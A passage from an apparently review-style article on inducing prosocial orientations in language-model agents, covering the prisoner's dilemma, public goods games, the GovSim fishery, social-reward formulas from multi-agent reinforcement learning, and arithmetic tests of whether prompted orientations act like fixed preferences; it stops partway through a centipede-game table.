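# Prosocial orientations in language-model agents playing commons and social dilemma games

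## Commons, repeated games and language-model agents

A prosocial orientation is a tendency to give weight to the outcomes of others, to fairness, or to a rule of cooperation. Since 2023, researchers have tried to induce such tendencies in language-model agents. Such an agent is a language model (the sort of system behind ChatGPT) that receives a description of a situation and replies in text, which a program then carries out as an action. Researchers either add sentences to the model's input or train the model further, then observe how it plays games in which selfishness benefits each player but hurts the group. Most of these games come from game theory and economics and are much older than language models. The details of their payoffs greatly affect what an experiment can show.

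### From the prisoner's dilemma to public goods

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma. Most accounts credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained language models on a version with these payoffs (the row player's points come first):

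| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 4 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. When both defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would get by both cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), this argument assumes nothing about the other player's intelligence or character. Each player only needs to know its own payoffs.

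Repetition can undo this, depending on what the players know about when the game ends. If both know that it has exactly ten rounds, the tenth is an ordinary one-off dilemma and both defect. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, so both defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. (People do not play this way. In long games, knowing the length makes little difference to their play until the last few rounds.) If instead each round leads to another with probability $p$, there is no known last round to reason back from, and a player can reward or punish what the other did earlier.

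The best-known way of doing so is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It is a simple form of conditional cooperation, which means cooperating only with those who cooperate. Against tit for tat, a single defection earns 4 points instead of 3. To return to mutual cooperation, the defector must then cooperate while tit for tat retaliates, earning 0 points instead of 3. The defector gains one point now but loses three in the next round with probability $p$, so there is no expected gain once $p$ reaches 1/3. Defecting forever earns 4 points once and then 1 a round, instead of a steady 3, and stops being advantageous at the same value.

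In the early 1980s Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Tit for tat won, and it won again in a second tournament whose 63 entrants had all seen the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and other players can easily work out what it is doing. Its reputation has since declined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it came fourteenth out of fifty in the one of several later reruns that most resembled the original. It also does badly when players occasionally make the wrong move, because two tit-for-tat players then fall into long runs of alternating retaliation. With the payoffs above, they average 2 points a round instead of 3.

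Even a purely selfish player would cooperate with tit for tat if it expected the game to continue, so a high rate of cooperation in a repeated game is weak evidence that a language model has a prosocial orientation. A partner who always cooperates makes a better test, because a selfish player would take 4 points from that partner in every round.

The usual model for more than two players is the public goods game. Each player starts with some tokens and can put any number of them into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. With five players, 10 tokens each and a multiplier of 2.5, a contribution of 10 tokens becomes 25 and returns 5 to each player, so the contributor loses 5 and each of the other four gains 5. Each player ends with 25 tokens if everyone contributes all 10, but only 10 if nobody contributes.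 If four players contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free-rider ends with 30 and the others with 20. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is above 1, so that the group gains from a contribution, but below the number of players, so that the contributor loses by it.

### The fishery

A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as the fish in a lake, that anyone can draw on and that collapses if overused. Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968 with a story of herdsmen on an open pasture, each of whom gets the whole benefit of an extra cow but bears only a share of the damage to the grass. The selfish act here is taking too much, rather than giving too little as in the public goods game. Also unlike in that game, what players take today changes how much they can take tomorrow, and total restraint is not ideal because players get no benefit from a resource they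 never use.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, in which language-model agents share a resource. In its main scenario, five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the program removes all five catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random, ton by ton, until none are left. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake has collapsed and nobody catches anything more. Otherwise, the run ends after twelve months.

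How much the group can safely take depends on the stock. The sustainability threshold $f(t)$ is the largest total catch in month $t$ that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. Writing $h(t)$ for the stock, and with fish that double,

$$f(t) = \max\{x : 2\,(h(t) - x) \ge h(t)\}.$$

That works out at half the stock: 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 tons per agent. Two months of fishing at 10 tons each and at 15 tons each go like this:

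| | Everyone takes 10 | Everyone tries to take 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at start of month 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total catch | 50 | 75 |
| Stock after doubling | 100 | 50 |
| Total demand in month 2 | 50 | 75 |
| Total catch | 50 | 50 (all that is left) |
| Stock after doubling | 100 | 0 |

After two months, the greedier group has caught an average of 25 tons per agent, compared with 20 in the other group. The greedier group then catches nothing for ten months, while the other group's total rises to 120 tons per agent.

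The temptation for a single agent is easier to see if only one agent takes 15 tons and the other four take 10 each. They catch 55 tons, and the remaining 45 double to 90. To refill the lake, the group can take only 40 tons in the second month, or 8 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent gets 23 tons instead of 20, and each of the others gets 18. If the group doesn't refill the lake and each agent takes 9 tons a month from then on, the greedy agent gains 5 tons once but loses 1 ton a month for the remaining eleven months, so it ends up worse off too.

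Piatti and colleagues point out that even a purely selfish agent in a repeated fishing game has to hold back now if it cares about its catch later, which is not true of the one-off prisoner's dilemma. An agent that empties the lake may be indifferent to the others, or it may have failed to work out what happens next month, and the catch alone doesn't distinguish the two. A prompt that improves the outcome could likewise be increasing the agent's concern for others or improving its planning.

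GovSim has six measures. The last two columns give the values for twelve months in which everyone tries to take 10 or 15 tons.

| Measure | Definition | All take 10 | All take 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival time | Months for which the stock stays above 5 tons | 12 | 2 |
| Survival rate | Share of runs that last all twelve months | 100% | 0% |
| Total gain | Tons that one agent catches over the run | 120 | about 25 |
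| Efficiency | The group's catch as a share of 600 tons (twelve months at 50), with a ceiling of 100% | 100% | 21% |
| Equality | One minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' total gains | 100% | a little under 100% |
| Over-usage | Share of individual catches above the sustainability threshold | 0% | 0% (see below) |

The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same amount. With five agents, the equality score can't fall below 20%, which is its value when one agent catches everything.

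None of these numbers measures cooperation on its own. Five timid agents who take 1 ton each a month keep the lake full for the whole year and reach an efficiency of 10%, while five who empty it in the first month reach 16.7%. Equality doesn't measure the size of the catch, so a group can score well when all its members catch almost nothing. Over-usage needs the most care because the formula, as Piatti and colleagues print it, compares each agent's own catch with $f(t)$, which is a limit for the whole group. A catch of 15 tons from a full lake is far below the limit of 50, so, read literally, the formula never counts the five agents who empty the lake in two months as overusing it.

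The number of runs is also small. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three scenarios, one with fish and two with the same arithmetic that use grazing land and clean river water instead. With 15 runs per model, a single run changes the survival rate by almost 7 percentage points. Their best model, GPT-4o, survived in eight runs, or 53%.

### How a language model becomes a player

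A language model by itself only continues a text. A surrounding program has to supply everything else the game requires, including turns and a memory of earlier months. In GovSim, this program follows a cycle that Piatti and colleagues adapted from "generative agents", an earlier design for simulating people's everyday activities.

At the start of the month, the program assembles a prompt, the text that the model will continue. The prompt begins with the rules, addressed to John, a fisherman who shares the lake with Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. It then gives the place, the date and a list of John's "key memories", such as that the lake held 100 tons of fish before anyone fished. It ends by asking the model to say how many tons John would catch, reason step by step, and put the final number after the word "Answer:". The program uses only that number, not the reasoning, to update the lake.

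After the harvest, a "mayor" announces what everyone caught, and the agents talk. For each remark, the program gives the model the conversation so far and prompts it to respond as a particular fisherman. The model outputs the remark and a choice of the next speaker. When the talk ends, the program prompts the model for anything in the conversation that John, one of the fishermen, needs to remember, and separately for general insights that follow from his memories. It stores the results and includes them in later prompts. An agreement to catch 10 tons each can therefore affect the next month's decision only if it is recorded in one of these steps, and it then appears as a sentence in a list.

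Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran the fishery in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and explain that the five agents in a GovSim community are normally separate instances of the same model, with different names and memories. Such a group may well agree more easily than a mixed one. Curvo and colleagues also built mixed groups, to see whether a weaker model follows a stronger one's lead. The prisoner's dilemma needs a much simpler setup. Tennant and colleagues describe the game in a prompt and read the model's answer as one of two moves.

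Any claim that an intervention changed an agent's behaviour needs a baseline, which is the model's default behaviour in the game when nobody has induced an orientation. Piatti and colleagues worded their instructions to avoid priming the agents for either cooperation or greed. But their prompt still gives each agent a name and an occupation, and it sets each fisherman the goal "to optimize his income in the long run over many months". It mentions negotiation and includes a worked example in which five fishermen take 30 tons from a stock of 90 and the lake recovers completely. It also omits that the run stops after twelve months, so the agents have no known last round from which to reason backwards. A different neutral wording might therefore give a different baseline.

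### Three places to intervene

The simplest intervention is to add an instruction to the prompt that says what the agent should value, or a persona instruction that describes the character it should play. GovSim uses a selfish instruction in one experiment, where a newcomer joins four established agents after three months with the goal of maximising its own profit and no concern for the others' welfare. Prosocial instructions work the same way but tell the agent to care about the others' welfare. Neither kind changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its output, so the effect can last only as long as the instruction, or something derived from it, remains in the text the model receives.

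A researcher can also add information or a reasoning step without changing the agent's goal. An example from GovSim is universalization, which means judging an action by what would happen if everyone did the same. Piatti and colleagues add a sentence to each agent's memory with the current threshold and a warning that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more. The sentence does part of the agent's arithmetic and contains no instruction to care about others. But it also draws attention to what everyone else is doing, which could prompt moral reasoning as well as calculation.

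The remaining option is to change the weights by fine-tuning, which means further training a model that has already learned to produce text. Its two forms differ in where the orientation enters. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples. For *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers defined one utility function for a purely self-interested player and another for a morally motivated one. They worked out what each player would do in a prisoner's dilemma in which one side moves first, and trained GPT-4o on those choices as the correct answers. The moral preference entered when the researchers computed these answers, before training began, and the model never received a payoff.

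In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a numerical reward, and training shifts its weights towards actions that earned more, so nobody has to specify the right move in advance. Tennant and colleagues did this with explicit rewards in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with tit for tat among the opponents. The result also depends on the opponent. Against tit for tat, a reward made up only of the agent's own points can produce cooperation, for the reason shown in the 1/3 calculation. Both kinds of fine-tuning can leave a tendency that persists without any instruction in the prompt, but how far it carries over to other games has to be tested.

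Researchers who train game-playing agents from scratch have long been able to make them prosocial directly by adding a social reward, a term that depends on the payoffs or actions of others. Such a term has an exact meaning, so that with the payoffs above, an agent that values the other player's points more than a third as much as its own does better by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Instructing a language-model agent to be considerate may have a similar effect. If so, the agent would trade its own gains against those of others at a fairly stable rate, and its choices would shift predictably when the payoffs changed.

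The instruction may instead work like assigning a role. According to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), a dialogue agent has no preferences of its own and only plays characters that appear to have them. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that the model plays all the characters consistent with the conversation so far at once, rather than a single one fixed at the start. On this account, the words "a generous fisherman" make behaviour that fits that character more likely, but a few months of provocation by a greedy neighbour could make another character fit better. The distinction between a changed reward and a role is easy to overstate. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* itself allows that the distinction starts to look moot once the role play has real effects, and overfishing empties the lake either way. But the two accounts lead to different expectations about how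 the agent will behave in a new game, with a hostile partner, or when generosity lowers its payoff more.

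## Social rewards in reinforcement learning and what each orientation predicts

We can judge whether an instruction to be considerate works like a reward only if we know what a reward would make an agent do. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, note that language models have "no natural analog of reward", so nobody can look up how much weight a prompted agent gives to another player's points. For older reinforcement-learning agents, which learn a game from scratch by trial and error, researchers set that weight as a number. Their formulas give exact predictions that can also be tested on language models.

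### Three social rewards

Most of this work used two simple video games in which five agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for every apple they collect. In Harvest, a common-pool resource game, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and they stop growing back in an area once the agents have picked it bare. In Cleanup, a public goods game, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river, which earns no points. Agents can also fine each other, losing 1 point for each fine they issue and 50 for each one they receive. Agents that learn only from their own points do badly in both games because they strip the orchards in Harvest and leave the river dirty in Cleanup.

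Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave the agents inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs. They started from a utility function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. With $N$ players and payoffs $r_1, \dots, r_N$, player $i$ has the utility

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

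The weight $\alpha$ applies to being behind (roughly, envy) and $\beta$ to being ahead (roughly, guilt). The formula assumes that all agents receive their rewards at the same moment, but on the grid one agent may eat an apple a few steps before another. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which old points gradually fade, $e^t = \gamma\lambda e^{t-1} + r^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $\lambda$ also affects how fast old points fade. These totals can get large. If $\gamma\lambda$ were 0.95, an agent earning 1 point every step would build up a total of 20, and if the others had earned nothing, a $\beta$ of only 0.05 would then cancel the whole point at each step. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

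Guilt helped more in Cleanup, and envy helped more in Harvest. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents collected many more apples than selfish ones, with two of the five regularly cleaning the river, while envy made no improvement. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little. Envy helped much more, even when only one agent in five had it, because that agent fined the others for taking too much, though the fines used up much of the group's gain. Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", since guilt produced cooperation only if the whole group had it.

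Inequity-averse agents have to see each other's points. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by rewarding agents for changing what others do. Agent $k$ receives a weighted sum of its own points $e^k$ and its influence $c^k$:

$$r^k = w_e e^k + w_c c^k, \qquad c^k = \sum_{j \ne k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\,\big\|\,p(a^j \mid s^j)\,\big].$$

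$D_{KL}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions over agent $j$'s possible moves. The first is based on what $k$ actually did, and the second averages over the moves $k$ might have made instead. If $k$'s move made no difference to $j$, the two distributions are the same and $k$ earns no influence reward.

Selfish agents scored 89 in Cleanup and 485 in Harvest, and the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues had scored 275 and 750. The simplest influence reward reached 1,073 in Harvest but only 190 in Cleanup. A version in which each agent predicts the others' moves for itself reached 392 in Cleanup but only 588 in Harvest, so neither beat inequity aversion in both games. (These are scores for the best settings, with five random starts each. Jaques and colleagues left out Harvest runs in which an agent never learned to collect apples, because one idle agent makes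 the orchard easier to sustain.)

Rewarding agents for influencing others can produce behaviour that looks kind. In a small test game, agents with this reward let a trapped agent out of a box in 88% of runs, while selfish agents never did. But freeing an agent also lets it react, and Jaques and colleagues warn that influence need not be cooperative. In a prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat, for example, an agent's move completely determines its partner's next move, so the influence reward equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability with which the agent made that move. An agent that cooperates nine times in ten would earn 0.11 for cooperating and 2.3 for defecting. The reward therefore favours whichever move is rarer and pushes the agent towards an even mix of the two.

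McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed an idea from social psychology instead. Social value orientation, or SVO, is the weight a person or agent gives to another's payoff relative to its own, expressed as an angle. They first defined an angle for any outcome, $\theta(R) = \arctan(\bar r_{-i}/r_i)$, where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents. It is 0° when the others get nothing, 45° when they get as much on average as agent $i$, and 90° when agent $i$ gets nothing. Each agent then has a target angle and loses utility in proportion to its distance from the target:

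$$U_i = r_i - w\,\big|\theta^{\mathrm{SVO}} - \theta(R)\big|.$$

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, with five playing at a time, in Cleanup and in a version of Harvest with separate patches. Equality is again one minus the Gini coefficient.

| Targets in the population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
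| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In the all-altruist populations, most agents worked for the benefit of the group and a few collected nearly all the apples. Jaques and colleagues had the same problem when they trained agents on their own points plus 0.85 times everyone else's. In Cleanup, they found no group with a total above 20 in which every agent ended above zero.

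Within a mixed population, agents with higher targets left more of the last apples in a patch uneaten and cleaned more of the river. This is some evidence that behaviour changes gradually with the strength of a social reward. But the evidence covers a narrow range, because McKee and colleagues measured this in one successful population per game, with targets averaging 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°.

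### Changing the game or speeding up learning

Researchers often call any added reward "shaping", but Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave the term a stricter meaning in 1999. Reward shaping in their sense changes how fast an agent learns without changing which policy (rule for choosing actions) is best. It adds a bonus of the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ is the situation before a move, $s'$ the situation after it, and $\Phi$ any score that depends only on the situation. Whatever an agent gains by reaching a high-scoring situation, it pays back on leaving. Over an endless game the discounted bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting situation, and no choice of the agent's can alter that.

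Suppose agents in the fishery played forever, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and $\Phi$ was a tenth of the stock. Keeping the stock at 100 tons would bring a bonus of $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$ every month, for a discounted total of −10. Letting it fall to 50 tons and holding it there would bring −5.5 in the first month and −0.5 in each later one, which also comes to −10. The bonus gives a learner an early signal that it is depleting the stock, but because the totals are equal, it gives no reason to spare the fish. The same holds for every player whatever the others do, so the game's equilibria don't change either.

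A social reward doesn't cancel out, so it can make cooperation the best move even for an agent with nothing left to learn. If an agent in the 3/0/4/1 prisoner's dilemma adds half its partner's points to its own, mutual cooperation is worth 4.5 to it and exploiting a cooperator is worth only 4. McKee and colleagues describe this with two terms from social psychology. The "given matrix" contains the payoffs set by the rules, and the "effective matrix" contains the payoffs players act on, which reflect their preferences.

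The same added term can still serve both purposes. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequity penalty, its benefit disappeared, which suggests that much of the benefit came from helping the agent learn, at the right moment, which action did the harm.

### Altruism as a weight

The thresholds from here on are arithmetic from the published formulas, not results that the papers report. They assume a game played once.

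Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a simpler SVO reward with no target:

$$\hat r_i = r_i\cos\theta + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta.$$

For angles below 90°, dividing by $\cos\theta$ gives $r_i + w\,\bar r_{-i}$ with $w = \tan\theta$, so the angle is equivalent to a weight on the others' average payoff. At 0° the agent ignores the others, and at 45° their average payoff counts as much as its own.

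In the 3/0/4/1 game, cooperating always lowers an agent's own score by 1 point and raises its partner's by 3 (from 0 to 3, or from 1 to 4). An altruist therefore gains by cooperating once $3w > 1$, which gives the threshold of one third mentioned earlier. As an angle, $w = 1/3$ is about 18.4°.

For people, the usual measure of SVO is a questionnaire that Ryan Murphy, Kurt Ackermann and Michel Handgraaf published in 2011. Respondents choose among ways of dividing money between themselves and someone else. With $\bar A_s$ for the average amount they keep and $\bar A_o$ for the average amount they give,

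$$\mathrm{SVO} = \arctan\frac{\bar A_o - 50}{\bar A_s - 50}.$$

Scores above 57.15° count as altruistic, those between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualist, and those below −12.04° as competitive. An angle of 18.4° is still in the individualist band, so an agent with an "individualist" weight can cooperate unconditionally in this game. The comparison is rough, because the bands describe average choices on a questionnaire, not weights in a formula. Still, an agent needs to put only a little weight on its partner's payoff to cooperate when giving up 1 point gives the partner 3.

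The threshold depends on the payoffs. Madhushani and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which exploiting a cooperator earns 5 points instead of 4. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator then gives up 2 points to give the other player 3, which requires a weight of at least 2/3 on the other player's points (33.7°). Cooperating with a defector means giving up 1 point to give the other player 4, which requires a weight of only 1/4 (14.0°). An agent at 25° should therefore cooperate with defectors and exploit cooperators, although a writer would be unlikely to portray a kind character that way.

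Papers also use different scales for the weight an agent puts on others' payoffs. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) give each agent its own payoff plus $\lambda$ times the group's total payoff, which includes its own. The agent then weights the other player's payoff $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ times as much as its own, so the threshold of 1/3 becomes $\lambda = 1/2$. However large $\lambda$ gets, the other player's payoff never gets more weight than the agent's own. Huang and colleagues argue that designers can calculate the minimum prosociality a given interaction needs, and this threshold is a simple example.

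The target angle that McKee and colleagues used works differently, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both reward the two players equally and so meet a 45° target exactly. Cooperating with a defector would give the agent fewer points and miss the target by 45°, so an agent with that target never does it, however large the penalty. It cooperates only with a cooperator, as an inequity-averse agent would. A group whose members all receive equally low rewards also meets the target, which may be why the all-45° populations had the most equal rewards in Harvest but earned almost nothing in Cleanup.

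### Fairness and universalization

An inequity-averse agent that defects against a cooperator in the 3/0/4/1 game gets 4 points and finishes 4 ahead, for a utility of $4 - 4\beta$, where $\beta$ is its guilt weight. Cooperating gives 3, so it prefers to cooperate when $\beta > 1/4$. Against a defector, cooperating gives $-4\alpha$ and defecting gives 1, so it always defects. An agent with $\beta > 1/4$ therefore does best by matching its partner's move.

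A penalty for unequal shares does little to protect a commons. If five agents each take 20 tons from the full lake in the first month, they empty it but incur no penalty, because their shares are equal.

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull turned universalization into a utility function in 2013. They called the player who has it *homo moralis*. If $\pi(x, y)$ is the payoff from playing $x$ against a partner who plays $y$, then

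$$U(x, y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x, y) + \kappa\,\pi(x, x).$$

The second term is what the player would get if its partner chose the same action, and $\kappa$ is the weight on that payoff. The player is selfish at $\kappa = 0$. Cooperating gives 3 against a cooperator, while defecting gives $4(1-\kappa) + \kappa = 4 - 3\kappa$. Cooperating gives $3\kappa$ against a defector, while defecting gives 1. Cooperating therefore gives more than defecting in both cases when $\kappa > 1/3$.

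The table has the effective payoffs for one example of each orientation.

| Agent's move, partner's move | Points | Altruist, $w = 1/2$ | Inequity-averse, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1/2$ | *Homo moralis*, $\kappa = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 2 | −4 | 1.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

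Altruism and *homo moralis* have the same threshold here, as they do whenever cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by a fixed amount $c$ and raises its partner's by a fixed amount $b$. Both then lead to cooperation above $c/b$. The 3/0/4/1 game therefore can't show whether an agent is weighing its partner's payoff or universalizing its own choice, however many times it is played.

A stag hunt can distinguish *homo moralis* from an agent motivated by altruism or inequity aversion. Two hunters each choose between hunting stag, which takes both of them, and hunting hare, which one can do alone. They get 4 each if both hunt stag and 3 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. Suppose the agent knows its partner will hunt hare. Hunting stag would give the agent 3 points less and the partner no more, so an altruist never does it, however large $w$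 is. An inequity-averse agent doesn't either, because it would also fall behind its partner. But *homo moralis* compares $4\kappa$ with 3, so it hunts stag alone once $\kappa > 3/4$, even though its partner gains nothing.

The five-player public goods game from the previous section distinguishes the orientations in another way. In that game, a full contribution costs the contributor 5 tokens and gives each of the other players 5.

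| Situation | Altruist (weight on the others' average) | Inequity aversion | *Homo moralis* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, partner cooperates | $w > 1/3$ | $\beta > 1/4$ | $\kappa > 1/3$ |
| Prisoner's dilemma, partner defects | $w > 1/3$ | never | $\kappa > 1/3$ |
| Public goods, others give everything | $w > 1$ | $\beta > 1/2$ | $\kappa > 1/4$ |
| Public goods, others give nothing | $w > 1$ | never | $\kappa > 1/4$ |
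| Stag hunt, partner hunts hare | never | never | $\kappa > 3/4$ |

The altruist's threshold in the public goods game depends on whether the agent averages the others' payoffs or adds them up. McKee et al. and Madhushani et al. both average them, so helping four people counts no more than helping one. Adding them up lowers the threshold from 1 to 1/4. An instruction to "care about the others" doesn't specify which method to use.

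### Five tests for an induced orientation

All five tests work in games that agents play only once, so a change in behaviour can't come from better planning for later rounds.

A stronger prosocial orientation should produce more cooperation, with the change centred on the threshold set by the payoffs. A perfect maximizer would switch all at once at that threshold. A noisier agent would change gradually, for instance by cooperating with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(3w-1)/\tau})$, where $\tau$ measures the noise. At $\tau = 0.5$, that gives 12% for $w = 0$, 50% for $w = 1/3$ and 98% for $w = 1$. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) found a graded response to SVO scores in prompts, but a model that merely associates "more prosocial" with "more cooperative" would respond in the same direction. The SVO angle at which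 cooperation passes 50% is more informative. It should be near 18° in the 3/0/4/1 game, and near 34° against a cooperator when the temptation rises to 5. A model that goes by the questionnaire's labels would switch at about 22° in both.

Even with a fixed orientation, an agent's choices should also respond to the payoffs. The default behaviour of GPT-4o shows why the choice of payoffs matters. Before training the model on the choices of two players, one of them *Homo moralis*, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* tested it in six prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first, and compared it with 112 people from an earlier experiment. The table gives the share who cooperated after the other player had cooperated, and the guilt weight $\beta$ that an inequity-averse player would need to do so.

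| Points for exploiting / cooperating / being exploited | $\beta$ needed | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 45 / 10 | 0.56 | 15% | 90% |
| 90 / 55 / 10 | 0.44 | 20% | 100% |
| 90 / 65 / 10 | 0.31 | 31% | 98% |
| 80 / 65 / 20 | 0.25 | 29% | 100% |
| 90 / 75 / 10 | 0.19 | 40% | 100% |
| 80 / 75 / 20 | 0.08 | 50% | 98% |

People generally cooperated more when cooperation required a lower guilt weight, with one small exception. GPT-4o hardly changed, and the researchers describe its cooperation as largely insensitive to payoffs, but these six games don't support a conclusion that strong. When the researchers fitted a utility function to the model's choices in this game and two others, they estimated a guilt weight of 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people. An agent with a weight of 0.61 should cooperate in all six games, because none requires a weight that high. The results therefore fit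 a strong aversion to being ahead about as well as they fit a fixed rule of cooperating with cooperators. Payoffs of 90, 30 and 10 (with 15 each for mutual defection) would distinguish the two explanations, because cooperation would then require a weight of 0.75 and an agent with a weight of 0.61 should defect.

Testing transfer to a new game needs the same care, because an orientation doesn't always predict more cooperation. Altruists with $w = 1/2$ and *homo moralis* with $\kappa = 1/2$ both cooperate in the 3/0/4/1 game, but in the public goods game the altruist (if it averages) should keep its tokens and *homo moralis* should contribute all of them. A model told to be altruistic fails the test if it hunts stag alone, even though hunting stag looks cooperative. Earlier learning agents don't set a high standard for transfer, because researchers trained them separately for each game, and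 Madhushani and colleagues found that selfish agents trained against a range of SVO partners still did poorly with new partners in the prisoner's dilemma.

An agent given an orientation of 30° should make the same choices whether the prompt states the angle as a number, describes it in words or illustrates it with sample divisions of money. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* lists such stability as a design goal, along with sensitivity to incentives. Contrary instructions are harder to interpret. If "from now on, think only of yourself" ends the cooperation, the instruction may have replaced one weight with another, as retraining an agent on a different reward might. That would show that the orientation depended on the text, but not that it never worked like a weight. A cleaner test would add text that leaves the goals and payoffs unchanged, such as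 a new job title or an insult from the other player. A model trained on moral rewards, like those of Tennant and colleagues, should pass this test even with no orientation in its prompt.

The right response to a defector depends on the orientation. In the 3/0/4/1 game, altruists and *homo moralis* above their thresholds keep cooperating with a known defector, while inequity-averse agents stop. A model that retaliates under all three instructions is probably following an ordinary norm of conditional cooperation regardless of its prompt. GPT-4o seems to follow this norm by default. Averaged over the six games, it cooperated 98% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 2% of the time after a defection. A prompt for altruism can barely raise the 98%, so its effect should appear as more frequent cooperation after a defection.

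## The view that a prompt can set a preference

The most hopeful account of prosocial prompts is that a model will act on whatever weight its prompt puts on other people's payoffs. On this account, the model needn't feel anything or have had a preference before it received the prompt. A designer could then use the prompt to set how much the model considers others, without any training.

There is real evidence for this account. Models prompted with higher SVO angles played more generously in two quite different games, and an instruction to maximise the group's total nearly eliminated defection in a prisoner's dilemma. Most doubts about the account concern what else the prompts contained.

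### What higher angles changed

In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let it continue. Saponara and colleagues used a version with a shared pot that starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each time a player passes. A player who takes the pot ends the game, keeping 75% and leaving 25% to the other player.

| Turn | Player who moves | A's points if that player takes | B's points if that player takes |
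|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | B | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | A | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | B | 40 | 120 |
| 5 | A | 150 | 50 |
| 6 | B | 60 | 180 |

If B passes on the sixth turn, both players get nothing in the "zero-end" version and 140 points each in the "fair-end" version.

Selfish players who reason backwards would end the game on the first turn. On the sixth turn, B would take in either version, since 180 points is more than 0 or 140. On the fifth, A should therefore take 150 points rather than end up with 60. The same reasoning applies to B on the fourth turn, and so on back to the first, where A takes 30 points and leaves B with 10. People are less selfish than this, and in the earlier experiment with 326 people that Saponara and colleagues used for comparison, the prospect of a fair ending encouraged cooperation, and people with higher SVO angles cooperated more.

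The payoffs also imply exact predictions for altruists. If both players put the same weight on each other's points and both know it, working backwards gives the following endings (calculated from the payoffs, not taken from a published result).

| SVO angle of both players | Zero-end version | Fair-end version |
|---|---|---|
| Below 11° | A takes on turn 1 | A takes on turn 1 |
| 11° to 23° | B takes on turn 2 | B takes on turn 2 |
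| 23° to 27° | A takes on turn 3 | A takes on turn 3 |
| 27° to 29° | A takes on turn 3 | Nobody takes |
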